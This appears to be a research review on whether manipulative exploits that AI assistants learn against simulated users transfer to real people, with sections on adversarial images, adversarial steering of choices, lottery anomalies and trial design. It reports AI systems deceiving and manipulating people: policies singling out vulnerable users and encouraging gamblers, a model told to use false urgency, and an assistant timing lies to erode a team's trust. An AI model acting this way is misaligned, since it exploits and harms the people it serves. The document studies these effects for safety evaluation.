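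Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*) reanalyzed those results and suspected that people were making educated guesses. One pattern contained an orange curve, and the network called it a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess if the other options look nothing like an orange curve, but much harder if they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People chose from four options, so random guessing would match the network's label 25 percent of the time. They agreed with the network 49.8 percent of the time when the wrong options were random, but only 28.5 percent when the wrong options shared visible features with the pattern.

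The choice of pictures also affected the results. Dujmović and colleagues first had 100 people pick the most and least convincing of five patterns for each label. New participants then agreed with the network far more often than chance on the most convincing patterns and less often than chance on the least convincing ones, although the network was equally confident about both.

Choosing the worst pictures biases the test against transfer, just as choosing the best ones biases it in favor. To estimate how well an exploit usually works, developers should draw conversations at random from those in which the policy used it. They should also let people do what real customers can do, such as asking a question or comparing hotels. If the only choices are to book or to leave, some people may book because neither choice fits.

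Part of the disagreement was about how to measure agreement. In one of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people chose from all 48 labels, and about 90 percent of them agreed with the network more often than chance. But the average person agreed on only about 10 percent of the pictures, compared with 2 percent for guessing. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45 percent of blindfolded people would also have counted as agreeing more often than chance. Counting people this way is reasonable for showing that an effect exists, but it doesn't measure the effect's size well.

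They also tested patterns that fooled almost all of ten networks. When the wrong options shared features with the pattern, any two networks agreed on the label more than 90 percent of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10 percent of the time. So even when ten simulations agree with each other, they can fail to predict how people will respond.

### Later results with longer viewing

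The flipped pattern in the 2018 experiment wasn't a perfect control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) repeated the cat-and-dog task with no time limit. People made mistakes on 13.5 percent of pictures with the original pattern and 8.9 percent with the flipped one. The original pattern might have covered details that people needed, while the flipped one covered other parts of the picture.

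They therefore showed people two altered versions of the same picture side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a certain object. The changes were at most half as large as in 2018. Each of three experiments, with about 390 people, used a different comparison.

| The two versions | What the comparison controls for | What could still explain a preference |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more catlike for the networks, and the same cat made less catlike | Both versions show a real cat, so the question makes sense | One version may just be sharper |
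| A picture altered toward "cat", and the same picture with that pattern flipped left to right | The patterns have the same size and statistics | One version may look more distorted |
| A picture altered toward "cat", and the same picture altered toward "truck" | Changing the question from "cat" to "truck" should reverse the choice | People may interpret an odd question differently |

People tended to choose as predicted in all three experiments. No single comparison rules out every other explanation, but sharpness or distortion alone wouldn't make people reverse their choice when the question changes.

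The effect on people was small. In the third experiment, which used the smallest alterations, people made the predicted choice 52 percent of the time, while a network that the researchers hadn't used to create the pictures made it 85.3 percent of the time. Subtracting the 50 percent control from both gives a transfer ratio of 2/35.3, or about 0.06. People's leanings on individual pictures were also weakly correlated with a network's, which a shared cause explains better than a few accidental matches would.

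Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects using networks trained to resist small alterations. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, alterations designed on ordinary networks barely affected people, but with alterations of the same overall size designed on a resistant network, people stopped reporting the original category about 90 percent of the time. These alterations could also steer people toward a chosen category out of nine 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent by chance. The pictures appeared for only 0.2 seconds, but the disruption was much the same at viewing times up to 0.8 seconds.

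The experiments measured the size of the alterations differently, so one can't compare their percentages directly. But the small effects in the other experiments clearly didn't show the limit of human susceptibility. Similarly, if people ignore exploits found with a crude simulated user, they may still fall for exploits found with a better one.

### How many people the test needs

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rough rule for the number of people needed in each of two groups:

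n per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two groups' booking rates and d is the difference between them, both written as fractions. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent limit on false positives, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a 10-point effect near 50 percent, n is 16 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 400. A more exact table, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, gives 389 for rates of 40 and 50 percent.

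| Booking rates | Difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 40 points | 24 |
| 20% and 28% | 8 points | About 460 |
| 20% and 22% | 2 points | About 6,600 |
| 49.5% and 50.5% | 1 point | 40,000 |

The first row is the effect of the scarcity notice on simulated customers, and the second is a human effect one fifth as large. Developers who chose a sample size based on the simulated effect would recruit 24 people per group and have only about a 10 percent chance of detecting the human effect. If they did detect it, they would overestimate it, because with so few people, a difference must be at least about 24 points to be significant.

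A test that finds no difference can miss a real effect. If each group has 400 people and both book at the same rate, near 50 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +7 percentage points. The developers should decide before the test what size of effect would matter, then check whether the interval excludes it.

The test participants also have to resemble the users. Akbulut and colleagues ran their studies in Britain, the United States and India. In 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, people differed significantly in how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them.

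### When only a few people are susceptible

If an exploit raises the booking rate by 50 percentage points among 2 percent of people and does nothing to the rest, the overall rate rises by 1 point. When the booking rate is near 50 percent, a test needs about 40,000 people in each of two groups to detect that rise.

A test needs fewer people if it measures an outcome that rarely happens without the exploit. For example, few customers would knowingly book a hotel in the wrong city. If the exploit raised the rate of such bookings from 2 to 3 percent, about 3,900 people per group would be enough to detect the increase.

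Testing each person many times also helps. Each person in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues judged between 140 and 950 pictures. With 100 trials of the exploit and 100 of the control, a 50-point effect would be obvious in a single person, and a group of 150 people would have a 95 percent chance of including someone from the susceptible 2 percent. But repeated testing only works for quick judgments that don't influence each other. It wouldn't work for a claim that only two rooms are left, because someone who has read it 100 times will stop believing it.

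The remaining option is to screen for susceptible people. Suppose a questionnaire flags 80 percent of them and 5 percent of everyone else. Of 10,000 people, it would flag 160 who are susceptible and 490 who aren't. The average effect among those flagged is about 12 points, so the experiment needs about 260 people per group. Filling both groups means screening about 8,000 people, a tenth of the number the experiment would need without screening.

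Screening raises an ethical problem because it deliberately tests the exploit on the people most likely to be hurt by it. The questionnaire may ask about debt, grief or addiction, and someone with a gambling problem may be less able to disregard a manipulative message after a debriefing. An effective questionnaire could also help someone else find the same people. This danger is plausible, since the policies trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out such users on their own.

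Screening participants for a trait is easiest to defend when the trait is mild and the exploit is harmless, as in a test of a low-stock notice on people who describe themselves as impatient shoppers. For serious vulnerabilities, the developers may have to rely on existing records and interviews, which won't show how large the effect is.

### Harmless stakes, consent and debriefing

Nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants, show how researchers can test manipulation without doing serious harm. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had told to favor one side. For some participants, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as false urgency. For others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

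The control group read cards that also favored one side, so both groups saw biased material. But reading cards differs from chatting in many ways, so comparing the two chat groups is a better test of the techniques themselves. The persuasiveness of the control cards also affects the result. In the supplement task, the cards were presented as reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model seemed less effective there.

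The researchers measured actions as well as beliefs. Participants could give up part of a small bonus (at most 3 dollars for Americans in the policy task) to support a charity, or use bonus money to invest in a fund or try a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictional, so nobody could take a harmful pill. At the end, participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to take a quiz on it. An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics oversaw the work.

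Other studies from 2026 handled consent in different ways. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate. Everyone who heard arguments for a conspiracy theory received a corrective debriefing before leaving. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) told people that a chatbot would imitate human behavior but not which conversational strategies it would use. The researchers revealed these in stages during an interview, and participants could then withdraw their data. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people were sometimes shown an answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and learned of the deception afterward. Shen and colleagues revealed their adviser's hidden goals at the end of the session.

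A consent form that says the assistant may invent shortages can spoil the experiment, because people will distrust the shortage notice. A more general warning about inaccurate information is a compromise, but it may still make participants more suspicious than ordinary customers and so lower the transfer ratio.

A debriefing at the end may not be enough, because short conversations can have lasting effects. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had people discuss immoral acts with a chatbot in five-minute rounds and checked their moral judgments again two weeks later. Researchers who change people's beliefs on purpose should follow up similarly to see whether the debriefing's correction lasted.

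Some exploits are too harmful to test directly on people, even with a debriefing afterward. For example, researchers should not have a chatbot encourage real gamblers to bet, as the assistants trained by Williams and colleagues did with simulated gamblers. They could instead have an assistant praise a bad plan in a game played for points, then measure whether players rate the assistant highly and follow its advice. This would test whether people reward such praise, but not how much a real gambler would lose.

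### Whether weak doses predict strong ones

Weakening the exploit makes it safer for each participant, but the experiment then needs more participants. If the exploit has half the effect at half strength, detecting that effect takes four times as many people. Testing 1,600 people at half strength instead of 400 at full strength reduces the total harm only if the weaker version does less than a quarter as much harm to each person.

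The image experiments suggest that weak doses can predict the direction of an effect. Veerabadran and colleagues found a reliable bias even with the smallest alterations, and it grew as the alterations did. In two of the three experiments, however, it grew faster for some target objects than for others, so the weakest effect alone would not have been enough to calculate the stronger ones.

The effect of manipulative language is less predictable. In the policy discussions, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8 percent otherwise. Yet Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. The model may have used them when people were already resisting, so this correlation doesn't prove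 that they backfire. But it is a good reason not to assume that doubling the number of manipulative techniques doubles the effect.

Testing several doses on both people and the simulation helps predict how people would respond to a dose tested only on the simulation. Suppose notices about 50, 20 and 10 remaining rooms raise simulated bookings by 5, 15 and 25 points, and human bookings by 1, 3 and 5. The transfer ratio is 0.2 each time. If a notice about two remaining rooms raises simulated bookings by 40 points, 8 points is a sensible guess for people. That guess would be too high if customers stopped believing the notice at such a low number.

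### Adding simulated responses to a small human sample

Simulated participants cost almost nothing, so a researcher can save money by testing a few people and simulating the rest. Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. One is to show that the simulation matches people on some tasks, then treat simulated answers on related tasks as if people had given them. The other, statistical calibration, uses human data from the same experiment to correct the simulation.

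The first is risky even when the simulation is accurate. Hullman and colleagues describe a test in which predicted labels were 90 percent accurate, yet the resulting 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to what the researchers are studying. With an exploit they almost certainly are, because the optimizer may have selected the message for the error it causes.

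One calibration method, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average like this:

estimate = people's average − λ × (average prediction for those people − average prediction for a larger group)

Suppose 400 people see the scarcity notice and 31 percent book. Given their profiles, the simulation predicts that 62 percent of them would book. For 10,000 other profiles from the same population, it predicts 60 percent. With λ = 1, the estimate is 31 − (62 − 60), or 29 percent. The simulation's large overestimate cancels out because it is in both predictions. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that these 400 people were slightly keener to book than the average customer. The developers do the same for the control group and subtract one estimate from the other.

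The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ goes to zero if the predictions are useless. It assumes that both sets of profiles come from the same population and that the simulation wasn't trained on either. If those assumptions hold and the samples are large enough, the estimate is valid however biased the simulation is.

How much simulated responses add to a test on people depends on how well the simulation predicts which individuals will book. With an unlimited supply of simulated responses, n people give as precise an estimate as n / (1 − r²) people would without the simulation, where r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 0.36 is equivalent to testing 15 percent more people. A simulation that predicts every customer will book after seeing the exploit adds nothing, because its predictions don't distinguish between people.

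The gains from adding simulated data to human data have been modest. In one case that Hullman and colleagues review, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, which made the sample as informative as one of at most 11,275 people. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to correct the simulation might be just as satisfied with the human data alone.

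In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (December 2026), Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues simulated the participants in two completed field trials that had encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in Ghana and one in Sweden. They used GPT-4o and four open-weight models, and fine-tuned the open models on related studies, on a pilot sample from the trial, or on both. In the Swedish data they held back for testing, a payment of 200 kronor had raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The four models fine-tuned only on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

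Fine-tuning on the pilot made the predicted vaccination rates much more accurate, but the models mostly reproduced the pilot's results, including its chance errors. The payment's effect was 1.6 points in the pilot and between 1.6 and 2.8 points in the models trained only on it. Across both trials, chance could explain the size of the pilot-trained models' errors, but it could also explain the size of the errors from predicting that no treatment had any effect.

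Using the models for calibration made the Swedish estimates more precise, by the equivalent of adding up to 15 percent more people, or about 250 for a sample of 1,657. But an ordinary regression using four questions about attitudes to vaccines came within 3 percentage points of the best model's gain for every treatment. Before paying for an elaborate simulation, the developers of the booking assistant could ask participants a few questions about their plans, such as how urgently they need a room, and adjust for the answers.

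A simulation can also help by predicting the direction of an effect. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) proposes asymmetric tests, which use this prediction but remain valid if it is wrong. For example, a standard test splits its 5 percent false-positive rate equally between increases and decreases. If the simulation predicts an increase, the developers could decide in advance to allow 4.5 percent for increases and 0.5 percent for decreases. They would then need about 18 percent fewer people to detect an increase, but about 49 percent more to detect that the message puts customers off.

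## What happened when exploits found in models were tried on people

In three sets of experiments, researchers fitted a model to people's choices, searched the model for weaknesses, and tried the resulting exploits on new people. Most of the exploits worked at least partly. But the models had been trained on data from people doing the same kind of task, with only a few possible answers. A language model that role-plays a customer has usually had no such training, so these results don't directly apply to it.

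### Steering choices between two squares

The adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues steered players toward one of two squares. During the human trial, the fitted model updated its summary of each person's behavior after every choice, and the adversary used that summary to decide where to place the next rewards. It could therefore react when someone drifted away from the target square, which a fixed message can't do.

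The researchers trained adversaries with 18 combinations of settings and kept the one that steered the fitted model best. With that adversary, the model chose the target square 76.4 percent of the time and people chose it 70 percent of the time. The transfer ratio, which is people's shift from an even split divided by the model's, was about 0.76.

Dezfouli and colleagues also fitted a network to 1,000 artificial players that used Q-learning, a simple rule that raises or lowers an option's estimated value after each result. An adversary trained on this network reached 73.8 percent against it and 73.4 percent against real Q-learning players, a ratio of about 0.98. The adversary did almost as well against the real players because the network had learned a simple process well and the test players followed the same rule as the training players. The larger loss with people therefore probably comes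 from flaws in the model of people or from differences between the two groups of people, not from the search method.

The researchers had no control group that played with randomly placed rewards, so the even split is an assumption. If people and the model would both have picked the target square 55 percent of the time with random rewards, the ratio would be 15 / 21.4, or 0.70.

### Exchanging the adversaries

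The adversary built for people and the one built for Q-learning used quite different strategies, so the researchers tried each one on the other's opponent. The table shows how often each opponent chose the target square.

| Adversary | Against the model of people | Against the model of Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Built for people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Built for Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Each adversary lost most of its effect when tried on the other's opponent. The one built for people fell from 26.4 points above an even split to 5.2, keeping about a fifth of its effect.

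Checking an exploit against another simulator can wrongly suggest that it won't work on people. The adversary built for people did work on them, but four fifths of its effect would have disappeared against Q-learning, a well-known model of how people and animals learn. A developer who ran that check might have dismissed the exploit as an artifact.

The swap also suggests that learning from human data mattered, but it doesn't prove this. According to Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, both swapped adversaries played against fitted networks rather than people, so the 58.1 percent is only a prediction about people. If the adversary built for Q-learning had also steered real people to the target 70 percent of the time, the human data would have added nothing.

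### Well-timed distractions and a game of trust

The second task tested self-control. On each of 350 trials, people saw one of two shapes. They had to press the space bar for the common shape, which appeared 90 percent of the time, and do nothing for the rare one. The adversary could choose when the rare shapes appeared but not how many, and it received no information about the player. It had trained on a model fitted to data from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order.

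People made 9.5 errors on average when the order was random and 11.7 when the adversary chose it. Dezfouli and colleagues call the increase modest but point out that the task leaves little room for manipulation. They give no matching error count for the fitted model, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated.

The analysis included only people who made fewer than 32 errors. This is a reasonable way to exclude participants who weren't trying, but it could also exclude those the adversary affected most. If the adversary raised some people's errors from 28 to 35, they would be left out and the measured effect would be too small.

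In the third task, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and an adversary playing the partner decided how much to return. The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' earnings equal. They trained both using a model of 232 people whose partner had repaid random amounts.

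Both versions worked on new people. The profit-seeking adversary, which played 209 people, earned significantly more than a random partner. The fair one played 155 people and left a significantly smaller gap in earnings. Both did slightly worse with people than with the fitted model.

In the trust game, too, simpler evidence would have suggested the right answer. In the records with random repayments, people generally invested more after a partner had returned more. The profit-seeking adversary repaid generously at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. Before recruiting anyone, someone who found this exploit could have seen from the records that it relied on people's tendency to reward generosity. They couldn't have worked out the adversary's total profit from those records, because it depended on how people would react over ten rounds to a partner who deliberately changed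 its behavior.

### Covariate shift in a fitted model

Dezfouli and colleagues warn of covariate shift in their method, because an adversary may push the model into situations that ordinary games don't cover and exploit its errors there.

Suppose the training games placed a reward on the target square in a random quarter of trials. About one game in 1,000 would then start with five rewards in a row. The records of 484 people probably include no such start, so a model fitted to them must extrapolate from shorter runs to predict what people do next. The prediction may well be right, since people who like a square after three rewards probably like it after five. It is less reliable when the adversary's sequence differs from the records in several ways at once.

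To reduce the problem, the researchers used small networks, with ten memory units for the two-squares task, eight for the self-control task and three for the trust game. A small network can represent far fewer odd rules than a large language model can, so an adversary has less to exploit.

Dezfouli and colleagues also propose a remedy for exploits that fail on people. The experimenter shows people the adversary's inputs, adds their responses to the training data, refits the model and trains a new adversary. These steps are repeated until people behave as intended. They conjecture that this will often work, but they didn't test it.

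If the booking assistant's exploit consists of three notices in one conversation, developers can measure part of the shift directly by counting how many recorded customers saw three. When the simulated customer is a prompted language model, they can't compare the exploit with the model's training data in this way, because that data is enormous, usually secret, and includes few records of choices like these.

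### Searching a network for irrational choices

The second line of experiments used lotteries. Under expected utility theory, a person assigns a utility to each amount of money and picks the lottery with the highest average utility. In the Allais paradox, people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Removing an 89 percent chance of $1 million from both options in the first choice gives the second choice, so no set of utilities fits both preferences.

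Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, looked for such contradictions automatically. They took 9,831 menus of two lotteries from a large public dataset of paid choices by online workers, and trained a small neural network on 8,831 of them to predict what share of people would pick each lottery. Its predictions for the other 1,000 menus were typically off by about 12 percentage points.

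Two procedures then searched for menus on which the network contradicted the theory. One looked for utilities that would explain the network's predictions, while changing the menus to make such utilities as hard as possible to find. The other altered a menu in ways that shouldn't affect the choice under the theory, until the network's prediction flipped.

The search found 881 violations in lotteries with two possible payoffs and 1,982 in lotteries with three. Some belonged to the same family as the common ratio effect, a well-known violation in which people switch from one lottery to another when the chances of winning each shrink by the same proportion. Others were new. The table shows one with three payoffs, with amounts rounded to the nearest cent and probabilities to the nearest percentage point.

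| | First menu | Second menu |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier lottery | 15% chance of $4.30, 61% of $6.17, 24% of $8.51 | 36% chance of $4.30, 36% of $6.17, 28% of $8.51 |
| Safer option | $4.63 for certain | 30% chance of $4.63, 67% of $5.04, 3% of $5.81 |
| Network's prediction | Most people choose the safer option | Most people choose the riskier lottery |

Under the theory, one person can't make both choices, as a short calculation shows. Utility has no natural scale, so let $4.30 have a utility of 0, $6.17 a utility of 1 and $8.51 a utility of h. If the person chooses the sure $4.63 in the first menu, its utility must be above 0.61 + 0.24h. Since $4.63 is less than $6.17, its utility must also be below 1, so h must be below 1.625.

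In the second menu, the safer option never pays less than $4.63, so it is also worth more than 0.61 + 0.24h. The riskier lottery is worth 0.36 + 0.28h, so anyone who prefers the riskier lottery must have an h above 6.25, which contradicts the first choice. Mullainathan and Rambachan suggest that choices may flip because the two menus are at different distances from certainty.

### Trying the lotteries on people

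The researchers picked 60 violations, half with two payoffs and half with three, and recruited 1,047 people. Each person was tested on 15 violations, presented as 30 separate choices in random order, and could win the payoff from one of the lotteries they chose. The table compares the share of people who showed each kind of violation with rates that Mullainathan and Rambachan take from earlier paid experiments.

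| Violation | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Choice flips when each lottery becomes more likely to pay its lower amount (includes the common ratio effect) | 11.4% |
| Choice flips away from a lottery that improved, toward one that got worse | 8.5% |
| Three-payoff lotteries like those in the example | 7.2% |
| Allais paradox, earlier experiments | 16% |
| Common ratio effect, earlier experiment | 15.6% |
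| Certainty effect, earlier experiment | 8.3% |

The rates for the violations the search found come from the paper's April 2024 version. Mullainathan and Rambachan's September 2025 revision still describes the rates as similar to those for the Allais paradox and the common ratio effect. Rambachan's CV, posted by MIT (2026), lists the paper as forthcoming in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal.

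After a correction for multiple tests, 48 of the 60 violations occurred at rates significantly above zero. This test is easy to pass, because careless mistakes also produce violations. In the example, the riskier lottery pays about $1.80 more than the safer option on average in the first menu and $1.20 more in the second. Someone who prefers the riskier lottery both times but picks the wrong option in 8 percent of choices would take the sure $4.63 by mistake and then choose correctly in 0.08 × 0.92, or about 7.4 percent, of cases. This is almost exactly the rate found for three-payoff lotteries.

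Mullainathan and Rambachan estimated how often people would have to make mistakes for that alone to explain the results. The median was 6.1 percent of choices for the three-payoff violations and ranged from 4.5 to 13.7 percent across the three kinds of two-payoff violation. A few individual violations would require mistakes in close to 20 percent of choices. An error rate of 5 percent is quite believable in an online survey, but 20 percent is much less so.

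The famous violations have the same problem. In the experiment that found the common ratio effect in 15.6 percent of people, 12.9 percent showed the reverse effect. Because the two rates are so close, much of the total may be noise. So even if the new violations are as common as the famous ones, that doesn't show that most of the new ones have a systematic cause.

The network predicted that more than half of people would choose the safer option in the first menu and more than half would choose the riskier lottery in the second, but the human trial measured how many people made both choices. If each share were 52 percent, anywhere from 4 to 52 percent of people could have made both. The violation rate of 7.2 percent is therefore compatible with the prediction but doesn't confirm it, and it can't be used to calculate a transfer ratio. The right comparison is between the predicted and actual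 shares of people who chose each lottery.

### What the lottery data could have taught the network

Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, raise a more basic objection to finding violations this way. The payoffs in the lottery dataset were drawn at random, so the same amount rarely appears in more than one menu. Without repeated amounts, one can nearly always find utilities that explain a person's choices. Lim and Strzalecki checked 4,741 people in the dataset and found none whose choices contradicted the theory in its pure form. They ask how a model could learn to distinguish the theory from its rivals when its training data don't contain enough information to do so.

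The objection is weaker if one assumes that people prefer more money to less. The pure form of the theory doesn't assume this, so it allows someone to prefer $4 to $5. When Lim and Strzalecki required utility to increase with money, they found violations by 414 of the 2,035 people who had faced menus that could reveal one. Mullainathan and Rambachan imposed the same requirement, so some of the violations their search looked for could have occurred in the training data.

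The Allais paradox could not, because it contradicts even the pure form. The network must have arrived at violations of that type by generalizing from different people's choices between different amounts. A neural network's design influences how it generalizes, so this could easily have produced artifacts. Some people then made the predicted combinations of choices, which is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence if mistakes can explain the rates.

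Lim and Strzalecki also show how to design a test in which ordinary noise can't be mistaken for a violation. The two menus should contain different lotteries, but the difference between the lotteries should be the same in each menu. In both menus of the Allais paradox, for example, the $1 million option has an 11-point higher chance of paying $1 million than the other option, a 10-point lower chance of paying $5 million and a 1-point lower chance of paying nothing. Under expected utility theory, its advantage is therefore the same in both menus. If noise depends only on the size of that advantage, as in a standard model of choice, the same share of people should choose the $1 million option in each menu. A reliable difference between the shares would count against the theory even if everyone makes mistakes.

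The matched control for the booking assistant should also be as hard to follow as the exploit, so that confusion causes the same number of mistaken bookings in both groups.

In 2,387 of the 2,863 violations, the network predicted that people would choose a plainly worse lottery, one that never offers a better chance of reaching a given amount and sometimes offers a lower one. None of these were among the 60 violations that Mullainathan and Rambachan tested on people. Such choices occur on 14 percent of menus in the original dataset, so these predictions may be realistic too. But the human trial covered only the kinds of violation that the researchers found most interesting, and its success rate may not apply to the rest.

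### An assistant that misleads a team

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) compared exploits based on two models of trust. They recruited 75 students in 25 teams of three and gave each team an AI assistant. In each of 25 rounds, the students answered a trivia question, saw the assistant's answer, discussed their answers and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team's score was the number of points given to whoever was right.

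In the first ten rounds, the assistant was correct 75 percent of the time. In the last 15, it timed its lies to lower the team's score, which required predicting how each one would affect the team's trust.

One version used a theory from earlier research on trust between people and machines. If the assistant has been right r times and wrong w times, average trust is

(1 + a × r) / (2 + a × r + b × w)

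where a and b set how much each success and failure counts. With both set to 1, eight right answers and two wrong ones give a trust of 9/12, or 0.75. Five more wrong answers lower it to 9/17, or about 0.53. Musaffar and colleagues extended this to teams by using different weights for people and for the assistant and dividing each person's total trust among all four.

The other version used a neural network fitted to how people in the game divided their points, without specifying a mechanism. Its inputs included the round number, who was right in the current round and how accurate everyone had been over the last five rounds.

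| | Theory-based model | Data-driven model |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 12 | 13 |
| What the assistant tried to do | Maximize the harm compared with having no assistant, with an added penalty based on its ratio of right to wrong answers | Minimize the team's score |
| How far ahead it planned | The rest of the game | Five rounds |
| Evidence of harm | p = 0.12 | p below 0.01 |

Average scores fell under both attacks, and the data-driven attack did significantly more harm than the theory-based one (p < 0.05). This direct comparison is better evidence that the attacks differ than finding a significant effect for only one of them.

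### Whether to trust a named mechanism

This seems at first to count against mechanism-based tests. The theory's proposed cause was believable and earlier research supported it, but the exploit based on it was the weaker one. The theory also predicted poorly how people divided their points, with a larger average squared error than a rule that gave everyone equal trust.

However, the theory correctly predicted that teams would give fewer points to the assistant's answers as its mistakes added up. It seems to leave out how quickly people lose trust in a machine, and perhaps other influences on trust within a team. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that people started with a high opinion of the assistant and may have reacted strongly when it failed an easy question. A correct mechanism can predict the direction of a response but get its size wrong, and an adversary that plans its lies using those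 predictions will mistime them.

The theory-based result is also imprecise. A test comparing each of 12 teams with its own earlier rounds would have only about a 35 percent chance of detecting an average harm of half a standard deviation, so a p-value of 0.12 is poor evidence that the attack was harmless.

The difference between the attacks also cannot be attributed to the trust models alone, because the assistants had different goals and planned over different periods. Researchers could separate these causes by giving the assistants the same goal and planning period and running more teams.

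It isn't clear how much of the harm came from exploiting trust. A team that always divided its points equally among the four answers would lose 12.5 percent of the available points if the assistant's accuracy fell from 75 to 25 percent, even though nobody's trust had changed. The experiment had no control group whose assistant lied equally often but at random. Comparison with such a group would show how much the timing of the lies added to the harm.

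The data-driven model was tested on the same game it had learned from, where such a model should do best. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, point out that economic theories carry over to new settings where black-box algorithms may fail. As Musaffar and colleagues acknowledge, the network needed immediate feedback on who was correct. A hotel customer may not learn for weeks that the assistant recommended a bad room. The theory at least predicts that trust won't fall until then, while the network would lack the feedback it needs to make a prediction.

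Musaffar and colleagues also gave the recorded games to four language models, which divided the points in the students' place. All four scored significantly lower in the rounds with attacks. The two reasoning models' scores fell the most, partly because they had been higher than the others' before the attacks began.

This result may not show that language models share the human weakness. The models received recordings that already contained the assistant's lies, and wrong answers lower almost anyone's score. The models also acted as outside moderators and weren't asked to imitate a student. Even if the weakness is shared, the result shows only that an exploit used on people can work on language models. Someone who finds an exploit in a simulated user needs evidence that it would work on people.

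### What the successful exploits had in common

In all three lines of experiment, the model was trained on the behavior of people doing the same kind of task as in the human trial. The search could also change only a few things, such as the timing of a reward, the payoffs and probabilities of a lottery, or whether an answer was right. An unusual sequence of rewards is still made of ordinary rewards, which people understand. The booking assistant, by contrast, can write any text, including a bracketed tag that no customer has ever seen.

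When these conditions are missing, exploits have worked less well on people. People saw no gain from an assistant that had learned to please a language model playing a user, and many altered images that fool a neural network barely affect people.

Developers could imitate the favorable conditions, for example by fitting a small model to their own customers' bookings and letting the assistant choose only the order and timing of 20 messages that customers have already seen. An exploit found this way would resemble the one with the two squares, so a transfer ratio near 0.76 would be a less arbitrary guess, but still a guess because that figure comes from one game. There is no good reason to start from 0.76 for an assistant that writes freely to a role-playing model.

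### Successes that reach print

These studies probably make transfer look more common than it is, because researchers and journals both prefer to publish exploits that work on people. Suppose 30 percent of exploits work on people, and researchers publish 90 percent of the successes and 20 percent of the failures. For every 100 exploits they try, they would publish 27 successes and 14 failures, so the published success rate would be 66 percent.

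Three papers are also a small sample. If each counts as one success, and nothing affected which results were published, the true success rate could be as low as 37 percent, because at that rate three successes in a row would happen about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). With the publication rates in the example, a published success rate of 37 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 12 percent. Those publication rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for this kind of experiment.

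A study's design can raise or lower its measured success with people. Dezfouli and colleagues chose their adversary for its effect on the fitted model, before any person had played against it. This doesn't favor success with people, and it may lower the transfer ratio by selecting an adversary that exploits the model's errors. They also excluded people who made many errors, which may have hidden some of the effect. Musaffar and colleagues used some early teams to adjust their procedure and left those teams out of the results. This is normal practice, but if the adjustments made the attacks more effective, the results show how well a tuned procedure works, not how often a first attempt does.

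Dezfouli and colleagues' proposed remedy for failed exploits would create the same problem if researchers reported only the last round. If each new adversary has an independent 30 percent chance of working on people, the chance that at least one works within five rounds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. A paper about the successful adversary might mention the earlier failures only as pilot work. To estimate how often exploits carry over, a team has to count every exploit it tried on people, including those from before it changed the model.

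## Reaching a verdict and acting on it

A team judging an exploit should start with the tests that take the least effort. It reproduces the exploit, shortens it and rules out responses that no person could give. It then searches records of human behavior, checks what strengthens and weakens the simulated response, and tries a different kind of simulator. After each result, the team updates the probability that the exploit is real, meaning that it would change people's behavior for a similar reason and by enough to matter. The team can stop testing once no likely result would change what it does next.

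### When the tests agree and when they conflict

Russo and Williamson's argument for using evidence of both correlation and mechanism came from medicine. *Precis of Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences* (Shan and Williamson, 2025) extends it to the social sciences. The two kinds of evidence about an exploit can combine in four ways.

| Do people respond this way? | Does a human cause fit? | Likely reading | Next test |
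|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A faithful response or an exaggerated human tendency | Compare the size of the effect with human data |
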